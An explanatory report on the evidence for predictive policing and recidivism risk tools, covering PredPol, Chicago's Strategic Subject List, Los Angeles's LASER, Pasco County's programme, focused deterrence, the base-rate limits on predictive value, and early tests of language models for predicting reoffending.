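Deterrence can't explain the misses in Plainfield, because officers there ignored the boxes. Where police do patrol the boxes, a low hit rate could mean either that the forecast was poor or that the patrols prevented crime. Suppose police patrol 1,000 boxes, each with a 2% chance of a crime, and prevent half of the 20 crimes they would otherwise expect. Ten crimes remain, so the hit rate is 1%. The hit rate would also be 1% if each box had only a 1% chance of a crime and the patrols prevented nothing.

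Mohler and colleagues found a hint of this effect in Southwest Los Angeles. The algorithm's boxes contained 4.7% of crimes when officers did not have the map and 3.9% when they did, while the analyst's share hardly changed. They took this as a sign that patrols were working, but the drop was only from 46 crimes to 38, which could easily be due to chance.

Deterrence can also distort later forecasts. If patrols keep burglars away from a box, its background rate falls and it drops down the list, so the patrols leave. Mohler and colleagues suggested correcting for this by adding patrol times and locations to the model. A department can avoid biasing its accuracy figures by withholding the forecast on randomly chosen days, as the researchers did in Los Angeles.

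### Why Los Angeles and Santa Cruz stopped

Neither city stopped because of a trial. Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in April 2020, when Chief Michel Moore said the department needed the money for other work during the pandemic. In 2019, its inspector general had reviewed PredPol and Operation LASER, the department's programme for listing high-risk people, but could not tell whether PredPol reduced crime because the records were inconsistent.

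Police first tried PredPol in the field in Santa Cruz. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Field Experiments from other disciplines*, the program flagged ten boxes a day there for each of three types of property crime. A new police chief, Andy Mills, suspended it in 2017. The city council's 2020 ban reflected concerns about civil liberties and about racial bias in the police records behind the forecasts, and predicting recorded crime more accurately would not have resolved those concerns.

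### A trial that could settle the question

RAND recommended a trial in which both groups of officers use the same tactics and work the same hours, so that only the source of the hot spots differs. The software should be compared with a map of the past year's crimes, which any department can make. Each week, a random draw could decide whether officers patrol the software's boxes, the map's boxes or no boxes. Crime in the software weeks could then be compared with crime in the map weeks to measure what the software adds, and with crime in the weeks without boxes to measure what the patrols achieve. Switching weekly instead of daily would reduce the risk that patrols under one condition affect crime under the next, and GPS tracking would record how long officers spent in each box.

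Such a trial would have to be large. The Los Angeles estimates imply that algorithm patrols prevent about 4% more of a division's crime than analyst patrols do. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, a trial would have to cover about 20,000 crimes across the two kinds of patrol, five times as many as in Los Angeles. It would need more if crime varies a lot from week to week. Several large cities would probably have to take part, with evaluators who have no stake in the product.

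Before paying for a trial, a department can run the software and the map on its old records to find the boxes where they disagree. The software can only do better or worse than the map in those boxes, so if the two choose nearly all the same boxes, the department needs neither the trial nor the software.

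## Whether listing high-risk people prevents violence

There is no good evidence that police lists of high-risk people in Chicago, Los Angeles or Pasco County, Florida, prevented violence. In Chicago, police commanders had little idea what to do with the names they received. That may have been a bigger problem than the forecasts, since researchers later identified 500 people there who had a one in six chance of being shot within 18 months. In Pasco County, deputies visited people on the list so intrusively that the sheriff eventually admitted violating the Constitution.

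### Chicago's first list

The Strategic Subject List started from research suggesting that people close to murder victims are at higher risk themselves. Police records don't show who is friends with whom, so the Illinois Institute of Technology, working for Chicago's police, used records of who was arrested together (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016, *Predictions put into practice*). Suppose police arrest Alan and Ben together for selling drugs, and Ben and Carl together for burglary. If someone then murders Carl, Ben has a "first-degree link" to a homicide victim and Alan has a "second-degree link", even if Alan never met Carl.

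The first version of the model used only these two counts over the past five years, with more weight on recent links. Each additional link raised the predicted risk by more than the one before. For a few people with many links, the formula gave a risk thousands of times that of the general public, so the developers capped the figure at "500+". These extreme figures were probably due more to the formula than to the people's actual risk.

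In March 2013 police put 426 people on the list. They had planned to include the 20 highest scorers in each district and everyone who scored 500 or more, but headquarters staff also used their own intelligence to decide who went on it. District commanders then had to act on the names, and their only specific instruction was to use existing gang programmes where possible. Seven of the 22 districts sent officers to contact the people listed, ten told officers to make contact if they noticed someone on the list, and five did some of both. Saunders and colleagues also watched 48 presentations at the meetings where commanders answer for crime in their areas, and nobody mentioned the list in 69% of them.

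### RAND's evaluation

Saunders and her colleagues, who worked at RAND, could not run a randomised trial because the police were unwilling to choose people by lot. They could still make a comparison, because some people with high scores had been left off the list while people with lower scores in quieter districts were on it. They started with 17,754 unlisted people who had at least one link to a homicide victim, and gave each a weight of

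*p* / (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the estimated chance that police would list someone with that record. A person with a 50% chance counted as one, and a person with a 10% chance as one ninth. The weighted group closely resembled the listed people in age, sex, race and past arrests, but it was only as informative as a sample of 273. The researchers adjusted for the differences that remained in risk scores and second-degree links.

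| Outcome in the following year | Likelihood for listed people, relative to the comparison group | Could chance easily explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting victim | 0.80 | Yes |
| Homicide victim | 1.04 | Yes |
| Arrest for homicide | 1.57 | Yes |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | No |
| Any recorded contact with police | 1.39 | No |

The study did not find that the list protected anyone, but it could have missed a large benefit. The margin of error for the list's effect on the likelihood of being shot runs from a 63% fall to a 75% rise. Across the city, there were about four fewer homicides a month after the list appeared. The researchers found similar falls when they tested start dates up to six months earlier, so homicides were evidently already declining.

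The increase in arrests for shootings is based on nine listed people and five in the comparison group. Since the researchers tested five measures of gun violence, there was roughly a 7% chance that at least one would show a difference this strong by luck. If the increase was real, Saunders and colleagues thought it more likely that police had used the list to find suspects than that the list had provoked violence. Chicago officers told the researchers that they looked at the list after a shooting. In *Predictive Policing Did Nothing to Prevent Violence in Chicago* (Morris, 2016), John Hollywood, one of the researchers, said that the programme "just got lost" among other initiatives until police needed suspects.

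The forecast was also too weak to affect the city's homicide rate much. Three of the 426 people on the list were killed within a year. That rate, 0.7%, was 233 times the average resident's, but Chicago had 405 homicides that year. If police had saved all three, and the people on the list had killed nobody themselves, the total would have barely changed.

### Later versions and the 2019 closure

The Chicago Police Department replied in *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016) that RAND had studied an obsolete model. The department called Version 5 "more than 3 times as accurate". This version relied mostly on a person's recent history, such as how often they had been shot or attacked and how often they had been arrested for violence or weapons offences.

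The claim that later versions of the list predicted better is plausible. On the first list, 6.8% of people were shooting victims or arrested for a shooting within a year. The developers later reported that 29% of their top 400 were involved in gun violence within 18 months, nearly three times the first list's rate after allowing for the longer period. But the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that neither the police nor RAND had evaluated Versions 2 to 5.

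A more accurate model would not have resolved RAND's main criticism. Saunders told Chicago magazine that her findings could still apply to the newer tool, and that officers received little training in what the list meant or how to use it. The inspector general's review supports her. About 16% of the people with a Version 5 score were confirmed gang members, but one district commander thought the figure was about 95%, and an intelligence officer thought 100%.

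By then the list covered nearly everyone the police had dealt with as a suspect. Anyone arrested in the previous four years, even for a minor offence, received a score, but a gunshot victim with no arrest record did not. By July 2018, 399,412 people had scores. Some arrests raised a person's score even if a court later acquitted them. The police also failed to update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, although the model was supposed to predict only 18 months ahead.

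The scores had two conflicting uses, offering help and singling people out for punishment, which were hard to keep separate. Police used the scores to choose people for home visits, where officers, community members and social workers warned of the danger and offered help. But commanders could also use the scores to select people for tougher prosecution, and someone who had been visited could face harsher charges if police arrested him again.

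The police shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, apparently for practical reasons. According to the inspector general, the $3.8 million in federal grants had run out, the department had no plan for continuing without them, and it still had not received the model itself from the university when it announced the closure. Since nobody had tested whether the later versions reduced violence, the closure is weak evidence about whether a better-run list could.

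### Predicting who will be shot

Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, used the same police department's records to make a much better forecast. They predicted who would be shot rather than who would be arrested for a shooting, because arrests partly depend on whom police catch. In the early 2010s, fewer than 10% of non-fatal shootings in Chicago led to an arrest, but police learn of most gunshot injuries because nearly all victims seek medical care and hospitals must report gunshot wounds.

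The model used boosted decision trees, like the one in the New York bail study, and 1,411 facts about each person. These included past arrests and injuries, and those of people involved in the same incidents. Heller and colleagues trained it on earlier years and then tested it on the 18 months from April 2018:

| Group | People | Shooting victims | Share of group shot | Share of all victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
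| Highest 500 scores | 500 | 83 | 16.6% | 2.0% |
| Highest 4,244 scores | 4,244 | 486 | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Everyone with a score | 327,181 | 2,827 | 0.9% | 67% |
| All of Chicago | 2.7 million | 4,244 | 0.2% | 100% |

The risk was extremely concentrated, yet most victims were not among the highest-scoring people. A programme that halved the risk for the top 500 would prevent about 40 shootings, or 1% of the city's total. Extending it to the top 4,244 would prevent about 240, or nearly 6%. A third of victims had too little recent contact with police to receive a score.

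An ordinary linear regression using the same facts did nearly as well as the decision-tree model, finding 443 of the victims in a group of 4,244, compared with 486. The model's predictions were about right on average for black residents but somewhat too high for the Hispanic men with the highest scores.

Heller and colleagues argue for using forecasts of who will be shot to offer services, mainly because wrong forecasts are then less likely to do harm. Of the 500 people ranked at highest risk, 417 were not shot. Giving one of them a place on a job programme might waste money, but it probably wouldn't hurt him, whereas repeated police stops could. The forecasts are also a poor basis for targeting shooters, because the researchers could not check how far victims and shooters overlap.

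At an estimated social cost of about $2.3 million per shooting, a programme that halved the risk for the 500 people ranked highest would be worth up to $190,900 per person, enough to justify very intensive help. But the halving is assumed, and an accurate forecast does not show that any programme can achieve it.

### Los Angeles and Pasco County

Los Angeles used a points system rather than a statistical model. Operation LASER, which started in 2011, combined extra patrols in hot spots with lists of "chronic offenders". Its designers compared it to laser surgery, with offenders in the role of tumours. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) sets out the points used from 2017:

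- 5 for gang membership
- 5 for being on parole or probation
- 5 for each arrest for a violent crime in the past two years
- 5 for each incident involving a gun in the past two years
- 1 for each "quality police contact", a term that the written instructions did not define

Each police area was supposed to list at least the 12 people with the most points, but some areas relied on officers' recommendations, and two of the eight that the inspector general visited ignored the points altogether. Of the 637 people in the database, 112 had no points. Among those with a detailed breakdown, 44% had at most one arrest for violence and about half had none involving guns.

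The list led to few encounters with police for most people on it. Officers failed to find the person in about 70% of the attempts they recorded. Many entries described arrests and stops, but the inspector general usually could not tell whether the programme had led to them.

The evidence in LASER's favour came from Justice & Security Strategies, the firm that had helped the police design it. In Newton, the first area to adopt the programme, homicides fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. Violent crime fell by 19% there but did not fall significantly in 18 other areas. Newton's drop could be a real effect of the programme, but the area also had the extra patrols, which can reduce crime without a list. The firm compared crime trends, so its study does not show whether people with more points went on to commit more violence. Police suspended the list in August 2018 and ended LASER the following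 April. A police spokesman called the data "inconsistent", according to a wire story in Government Technology.

In Pasco County the response did more obvious harm. The sheriff's office listed "prolific offenders", many of them under 18, using what *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024) calls a "crude computer algorithm". Wilson works for the Institute for Justice, which represented residents who sued. The programme targeted almost 1,000 people in five years, according to *Targeted* (McGrory and Bedi, 2020). A former deputy described the orders as "Make their lives miserable until they move or sue." *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (Reason, 2024) reported that body camera footage supported claims that deputies retaliated against residents by citing them for trivial breaches of local codes.

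The sheriff's office described the programme's purpose much as Chicago's police had described theirs. In 2022 a spokeswoman said that it connected past offenders with "resources to break the cycle of recidivism" and had reduced crime. In the Tampa Bay Times' *Read the Pasco Sheriff's Office response to our investigation*, the office credited the programme with a fall in property crime since 2011. But property crime fell across the United States during the 2010s, so without a comparison with similar counties, the local fall is weak evidence that the programme worked. It also doesn't show whether the list was accurate, because that depends on how many of the people on it went on to offend.

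In December 2024, just before a trial, the Pasco County sheriff settled and promised never to resume the programme. In the settlement, he conceded that deputies had violated the Fourth Amendment, which limits police searches. The "prolific offender checks" went beyond knocking on a stranger's door, which anyone may do, according to Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff's Office Agrees To End 'Predictive Policing' Program That Targeted Students*. A fund run by Florida's sheriffs' association paid the $105,000 settlement, according to 101.5 Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff's Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*.

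### Focused deterrence

Focused deterrence also singles out a few people, but it starts with a plan for what to tell them. Police, prosecutors, social workers and respected local people typically meet members of a violent group, warn that further shootings will bring swift punishment, and offer help to anyone who wants to leave. Officers and community members choose the participants based on what they know about current disputes, usually without a statistical forecast.

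The evidence for this approach is more encouraging than for any of the police lists above. In 2012, the criminologists Anthony Braga and David Weisburd reviewed studies of the approach and found it promising for reducing violence in the places that tried it. In 2018, they and Brandon Turchan updated the review to cover 24 evaluations and again found a moderate reduction in crime.

None of the 24 studies was a randomised trial, and the better-designed ones found smaller effects. Cities often start such programmes when violence is unusually high, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. Saunders and colleagues point out that the studies in the 2012 review measured crime in whole communities rather than following the people who received warnings. The reviews therefore can't show whether police chose the right people or whether an algorithm would choose better ones.

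Chicago came close to combining the two approaches. In one of the 22 districts during the first year, the commander or a deputy went with someone from a non-profit that helps former offenders to visit people on the list. Fewer than 5% of the people on the list lived in that district, too few to affect RAND's results. The department later extended these visits to every district, but some commanders misunderstood the scores that helped decide whom to visit.

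### New limits and new uses

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some predictions about individuals, however accurate they are. Article 5 prohibits using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on personality traits. The ban does not cover AI that helps a human assess someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts. As worded, it also does not cover predictions of who will become a victim or, generally, of where crime will happen.

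The ban's effect depends on how "solely" is interpreted. Chicago's first scores came entirely from profiling, but staff reviewed the names before police acted on them. If a quick review like that exempts a list, the ban will stop very little. Few lists of predicted offenders would be legal, however, if the reviewer must have facts that connect the person to an actual crime.

Britain's Ministry of Justice has studied whether official data could improve predictions of who will kill. The campaign group Statewatch revealed the work, originally called the Homicide Prediction Project, in April 2025. The ministry said the project was only research and used records of convicted offenders to understand the risk of serious violence by people on probation. Statewatch said the data also covered people without convictions, which officials denied. The ministry had not published any accuracy figures by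 then, but because homicide is so rare, most people flagged would probably not go on to kill.

The US Border Patrol flags drivers rather than keeping a list of likely shooters. The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that the agency uses number-plate readers and an algorithm to pick out cars with suspicious routes, and that local police may then stop them for a minor traffic offence. The units that analyse Americans' financial activity appear to work similarly. To judge the accuracy of either system, outsiders would need to know how many drivers the agency flagged, how many of them police searched, and how often they found something illegal, along with the same figures for drivers stopped at random. Reports of a few large drug seizures can't replace those figures.

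### How to tell a bad forecast from a bad response

A city could test the forecast and the response separately. It would make two lists of people at risk of being shot, one from a model and one from outreach workers who know the neighbourhood, and randomly assign the people on each list to one of three groups. The first group would get an offer of work and therapy, the second a visit with a warning and an offer of help, and the third only the services normally available. The city could judge each list's accuracy from the third group, because nobody would have acted on the forecast for those people. It could then measure the effect of each response by comparing the first two groups with the third.

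READI Chicago offered men 18 months of paid work and cognitive behavioural therapy. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of the programme that randomly assigned 2,456 men to receive an offer or not. A model closely related to Heller's chose some of the men, outreach workers chose others, and the rest came from jails and prisons. The group without an offer had 11.4 shooting and homicide victimisations per 100 men over 20 months, so the men referred were clearly in danger.

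READI did not significantly reduce the study's main measure, which combined being shot with arrests for shootings and other serious violence. Among men referred by outreach workers, however, participants had 79% fewer arrests for shootings and homicides, and a later version of the study by Bhatt and colleagues estimated that they had 43% fewer victimisations. The researchers had planned in advance to look at this group, which makes the result more credible than if they had chosen the group afterwards.

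Outreach workers also seem to have known things that the model's predictions did not reflect. The men they referred were later involved in gun violence more often than other men with the same predicted risk. But the benefits appeared only among referred men whose predicted risk was also high. This finding about benefits was exploratory and needs to be replicated. If it holds up, a city should use the model and outreach workers together.

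READI did not test police warnings, so the larger trial is still worth running, and a good forecast would make it feasible. Heller and colleagues calculated that if 12.3% of the untreated group would be shot, a trial needs 680 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that risk. Testing both responses on both lists would therefore take about 2,000 people, fewer than READI enrolled. With a list like Chicago's first, on which 0.7% of people died in a year, detecting a halving of deaths would take about 13,000 people.

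The main outcome should be gunshot injuries, including those recorded by hospitals. Arrests would be misleading if police looked for suspects among the people they had visited, as they may have done in Chicago. Where it can, the city should assign whole groups of associates to be warned or not, because a warning to one gang member may change what his friends do. That would require more people in the study, but comparing warned and unwarned members of the same gang could show no effect even if the warning changed how all of them behaved.

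## How accurately reoffending can be predicted

Tools that predict reoffending usually reach an AUC of about 0.7. Simple point counts, commercial questionnaires and modern machine learning all score close to that, as did ordinary people in one well-known experiment after reading a few lines about each defendant. This is clearly better than guessing, but because serious violence is rare, a tool with this accuracy will be wrong about most of the people it flags as likely to be violent.

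### What the reviews found

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi bring together three reviews. Desmarais and colleagues (2021) covered six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA. A 2022 review by Fazel and colleagues covered nine tools used in sentencing, and their 2012 review pooled 68 studies from 13 countries.

| Review | What it covered | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Desmarais, 2021 | Pretrial tools | 0.64 to 0.73 |
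| Fazel, 2022 | Sentencing tools, all studies | 0.42 to 0.82 |
| Fazel, 2022 | Sentencing tools, studies of more than 500 people | 0.57 to 0.75 |
| Fazel, 2012 | Any offending | 0.66 on average |
| Fazel, 2012 | Violent offending | 0.72 on average |
| Fazel, 2012 | Sexual offending | 0.74 on average |

An AUC of 0.42 would mean a tool ranked people slightly less accurately than random guessing. Results that extreme appear only in the smaller studies, where chance has more influence.

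An AUC of 0.7 means that if a probation officer compares two men, one who will reoffend and one who will not, the one who will reoffend has the higher score about seven times in ten. Her real job is harder because she has no such pair to compare. She has one file with a score of 6 out of 10, and has to decide whether that is high enough to matter.

The reviews contain little about calibration because few studies report it. Agencies can be even less clear about accuracy. Cartwright (2026) reported in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that the state planned to start testing a new prisoner classification system on 1 December 2026. Officials expected its predictions of violence to be about 30% more accurate, but did not explain the figure in their announcement. If they meant the AUC, a tool at 0.65 would rise to about 0.85, higher than any in these reviews. If they meant the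 positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct might rise from 10% to 13%.

### Lay people and a two-fact formula

The best-known challenge to commercial tools is *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018). They used the Broward County records that Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) had gathered for *Machine Bias*, their investigation of COMPAS. Dressel and Farid recruited several hundred people online and showed each one short descriptions of 50 defendants, listing each defendant's age, sex, current charge and previous offences. Participants predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years, and learned after each answer whether they were right.

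The average participant was right about 62% of the time. When 20 people voted on each defendant, the majority was right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid then built a formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions, and it was right about 67% of the time. These figures are all modest, since predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right just over half the time.

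In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result. Under other conditions, the algorithms predicted more accurately than people, especially when participants received no feedback. People learn the base rate from instant feedback, because someone who keeps hearing that they predicted too many arrests will start to predict fewer. Judges lack this advantage because they seldom learn what happened to the people they released.

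Route Fifty's *AI pulls ahead in recidivism prediction* (2020) reports that people could compete with algorithms when they had only a few facts about each defendant, but fell well behind when they had many. This fits older research comparing formulas with experts.

Route Fifty also reported that the algorithms were nearly 90% accurate in some tests. But Lin and colleagues had included violent reoffending, which involved only about one defendant in ten, so predicting that nobody would reoffend violently would also have been nearly 90% accurate. Their reply reestablishes that the tools predict better than untrained people, but it does not show that the tools predict better than the reviews suggest.

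### Why complex models gain little

In 2021 the US National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the Justice Department, ran a contest that might have revealed any large advantage of newer methods. It gave entrants records of about 26,000 people released on parole in Georgia and let them use any method to forecast which parolees would be arrested in each of the next three years. The judges used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for an arrest and 0 for none), so lower scores are better.

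About 29% of the parolees were arrested in the first year, so an entry that gave everyone a 29% risk would have scored 0.29 × 0.71, or about 0.21. The leading entries did only modestly better than this and had very similar scores, although the teams used quite different methods.

The contest also offered prizes for fairness. Entries lost points if they wrongly flagged black and white parolees at different rates, with a flag defined as a forecast of 50% or more. George Mohler, the co-founder of PredPol, and Michael Porter showed in *A note on the multiplicative fairness score in the NIJ recidivism forecasting challenge* (2021) that an entrant could easily avoid the penalty by lowering every forecast to just under 50%. Nobody would then be flagged, so both error rates would be zero. This did at least as well as the sophisticated methods they tried.

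Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that the method matters so little because court records are simple. Machine learning is most useful when data contain complicated patterns, as images, sound and text do. Court records contain a few facts, such as age and previous convictions, and risk tends to rise or fall steadily with each, which a points system can capture. The facts also overlap, since a man with many convictions usually has many arrests and started young, so adding more facts provides little new information.

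Even when a complex model discovers a real pattern, it may not help much. Suppose a simple model gives 100 young men a 50% risk each. Whatever it predicts for them, it will be wrong about roughly 50. A better model finds that the risk is 45% for the half with jobs and 55% for the half without. If it predicts no arrest for the first half and an arrest for the second, it will still be wrong about 45 of the 100. (The numbers are invented.)

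A recent test comes from Catalonia, where prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to inform decisions about parole and the conditions of imprisonment. RisCanvi applies logistic regression to 43 facts, 23 of which can change during a sentence. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, assembled data on 17,542 releases, 17 times as many as RisCanvi's developers had used. They trained two kinds of model on the earlier releases: CatBoost, a boosted decision-tree method that an outside audit had recommended as a replacement, and a simple scoring system that adds up whole-number points.

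They tested the models on 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% returned to prison for a new crime within five years. Scaled to 1,000 people, the results look like this:

| Method | Returners missed, out of 290 | Others wrongly flagged, out of 710 | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict that nobody returns | 290 | 0 | 71% |
| RisCanvi | 244 | 37 | 72% |
| CatBoost | 35 | 331 | 64% |
| Simple scoring system | 49 | 305 | 65% |

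The simple system did about as well as the decision trees, and prison staff can read its points. RisCanvi has the highest accuracy in the table, but only because it rarely flags anyone, and it misses more than four in five of the people who return. Balanced accuracy averages the share of returners flagged and the share of others not flagged. Both newer models score 70–71% on this measure, compared with 55% for RisCanvi.

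Singh and Castillo credit the improvement to more and better data. But they designed the scoring system to maximise balanced accuracy, so some of the improvement may instead come from the cutoff each model uses to classify someone as likely to reoffend. Comparing the models' AUCs, which don't depend on a cutoff, would show whether it does.

Complex models do sometimes help, as decision trees did in the New York bail study, but even there the AUC was only about 0.71.

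### When the outcome is rare

The probability that a flag for violence is right is its positive predictive value (PPV). It depends on the base rate, *π*; the sensitivity, *s*, which is the share of people who will reoffend whom the tool flags; and the specificity, *c*, which is the share of people who will not reoffend whom the tool does not flag.

Out of *N* people, *Nπ* will reoffend, and the tool flags *sNπ* of them. The other *N*(1 − *π*) will not reoffend, and the tool wrongly flags a share 1 − *c* of them. Dividing the correct flags by all flags, and cancelling *N*, gives

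PPV = *sπ* / [*sπ* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *π*)]

Take a tool with an AUC of 0.70 and a cutoff at which it flags 46% of the people who will reoffend and 20% of those who will not. (These two rates fit that AUC if the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width.) For 1,000 people, only the base rate changes from one row to the next:

| Base rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Positive predictive value |
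|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 230 | 100 | 70% |
| 10% | 46 | 180 | 20% |
| 3% | 14 | 194 | 7% |

If only 3% of people reoffend, wrongly flagging a fifth of the other 97% produces far more false flags than correct ones.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) gives positive predictive values of about 70%, 25% and 10% for the same AUC and base rates. The last two are higher than in the table because they imply stricter cutoffs. At a 3% base rate, the positive predictive value rises to 10% if the tool flags only 5% of the people who will not reoffend, but the tool then catches only 18% of the people who will, down from 46%.

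Pollanen's main result comes from rewriting the formula in terms of odds:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = [*s* / (1 − *c*)] × [*π* / (1 − *π*)]

The first bracket on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the tool is to flag someone who will reoffend than someone who will not. For a flag to be right at least half the time, the left side must be at least 1, so the likelihood ratio must be at least (1 − *π*) / *π*. At a base rate of 3%, that is 97/3, or about 32.

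In most American jurisdictions, 2–5% of released defendants are arrested for a violent felony before trial. For half of its flags to be correct, a tool must be 49 times as likely to flag a defendant who will be arrested as one who won't if the rate is 2%, and 19 times as likely if it is 5%. Pollanen estimates that this ratio is between 2 and 6 for current tools. In the Broward County data, COMPAS had a ratio of 4.3 for violent reoffending. Because the study used a broad definition of violence, the base rate was 17.3%, and 47% of the flags were correct. With the same ratio and a base rate of 3%, only 12% of the flags would be correct.

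Developers cannot fix this by recalibrating the scores. Restating "high risk" as 12% makes the label more accurate but leaves everyone in the same order. A strict enough cutoff could work in theory, but it would miss almost all the people the tool is meant to identify. With an AUC of 0.70, bell-shaped scores and a 3% base rate, a tool whose flags were right half the time would catch only about one in 50,000 of them.

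Pollanen converts these figures into a "number needed to detain". At a likelihood ratio of 4 and a base rate of 3%, a court has to detain nine flagged defendants to prevent one of them from committing a violent offence. He proposes printing this number on the risk report, along with a warning that the flag is right about one time in nine.

He also notes that his data come from one county and count arrests rather than violence itself. The base rates come from released defendants, who may be less dangerous than those whom judges detained, but he replies that doubling the rate from 3% to 6% would still require a ratio of about 16. He bases the 50% standard on an analogy with the civil standard of proof, since American law sets no fixed probability for detention. He limits the argument to confident decisions about individuals when the outcome is rare. It is much weaker for arrests of any kind,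 where base rates are 20–30%, and it does not rule out using scores to plan services or offer help.

The formula also applies to judges. A judge who relies on instinct to detain a defendant as dangerous needs the same likelihood ratio of 32 to be right half the time, and nothing suggests that judges achieve it. The result is a good argument against confident predictions that a particular defendant will be violent, whoever makes them, but it is not a good argument for ignoring the score, because a flag that raises the estimated risk from 3% to 11% still gives a court useful information.

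### Equally accurate models that disagree

Two equally accurate models can disagree about the same person. Suppose each is wrong about 30 people out of 100. They never disagree if they are wrong about the same 30, but they disagree about 60 if none of their mistakes overlap.

Singh and Castillo looked for points systems that could predict reoffending in Catalonia. They kept 78 that performed within one percentage point of the best one they had found and had similar error rates across groups of inmates. The points given to particular facts varied a lot between these systems, so a prison service could reasonably have adopted any of them, and its choice would have changed how it weighed an inmate's record.

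The predictions varied much less than the points did. Two systems picked at random made the same prediction for 91% of inmates, and all 78 made the same prediction for nearly 70%. Singh and Castillo derived the lowest possible average agreement between pairs of models in any set. For 78 models that are each wrong about a third of the time, that minimum is roughly 55%. The 78 systems agreed far more often than this because they tended to be wrong about the same people.

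Most of the disagreement concerned inmates whose scores were close to the cutoff. The systems gave the same inmate slightly different scores, but these fell on opposite sides of the cutoff and so produced opposite labels. Parole can depend on the label, so one remedy is for agencies to show staff how close each score is to the cutoff.

Singh and Castillo prefer to give each inmate the lowest score that any of the 78 systems assigns, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. In the test above, this would have wrongly flagged 197 people instead of the simple system's 305, but it would have missed 90 returners instead of 49. Any stricter cutoff would involve a similar trade-off, but their rule also gives a reason for deciding who gets the benefit of the doubt.

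These results may be unusually reassuring. Earlier studies often found more disagreement, including on the COMPAS data. Singh and Castillo required that progress in prison never raise an inmate's score, and this rule and the requirement of similar error rates probably excluded some of the odder models. They also searched only one family of simple models, so a different method might have produced a good model that reversed some inmates' labels.

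### Whether language models do better

Large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, might raise the limit on how accurately reoffending can be predicted. They are trained on a great deal of text about crime, so they might interpret the usual facts better. They can also use documents that a points system cannot.

There is little sign so far of the first benefit. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) compared three earlier language models with COMPAS and with human predictions. According to *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026), the language models generally underperformed in that comparison.

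Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, had no more success predicting reoffending among 1,003 people arrested on drug charges in Washington, DC. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model, whether each defendant would be arrested again, and it predicted that none would. They then gave it pairs of defendants, asked which was more likely to reoffend, and scored each person by how often the model picked them. Adding this score to the recorded facts did not improve the predictions.

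Lowe and colleagues gave a weak language model a hard test, pairing only defendants whom a conventional model had already rated as similar. The language model relied heavily on past arrests and convictions, which usually predict reoffending but did not in this sample. Even age, the most useful fact, was a weak predictor, so a stronger language model would also have had little useful information.

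Predicting reoffending from text looks more promising. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (Nath, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses about 206,000 messages from low-security correctional facilities, where residents write each other short notes of praise or criticism as part of their therapy. The researchers also had records of who returned to prison within three years. They used BERT, an older language model, to turn each message into a list of 768 numbers, then trained models to predict from those numbers who would return.

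Facts known before the residents arrived gave an AUC only slightly above 0.5. Adding the short messages residents sent each other raised it to between 0.70 and 0.72, a striking gain from such brief text. But this only brought a very poor forecast up to the usual level, so the study does not show that messages would improve a tool that already had a good criminal history. Residents might also choose their words more carefully if they knew a computer was using their messages to judge their risk.

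The most encouraging result comes from parole hearings. Laqueur and Copus (2026), in *Computational Clinical Judgment*, asked seven language models to assess the risk of rearrest from 113 hearing transcripts. GPT-5, which had not been trained for the task, did better than a machine-learning model trained on 4,000 cases with 91 recorded facts each. However, the reasons GPT-5 gave did not reliably explain its predictions. This is a serious problem for a parole board, which may have to tell a prisoner why it denied him parole.

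With 113 cases, the size of any advantage is very uncertain. If a third of the people were rearrested, the margin of error around an AUC of 0.70 would be about ±0.11. Comparing two methods on the same people reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but the test needs to be repeated on a much larger group and with newer models, since GPT-5 is no longer OpenAI's latest.

### Missing data, noisy outcomes or chance

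If information is missing, people who know the defendant could supply some of it. A court file does not show that he has stopped drinking or is about to move in with a brother who sells drugs. The parole transcripts are evidence for this view, as are the Chicago outreach workers who seemed to know things about young men's risk that a model had missed. The New York bail study is evidence against it, because judges there could see and hear each defendant, and what they learned seems to have made their decisions worse.

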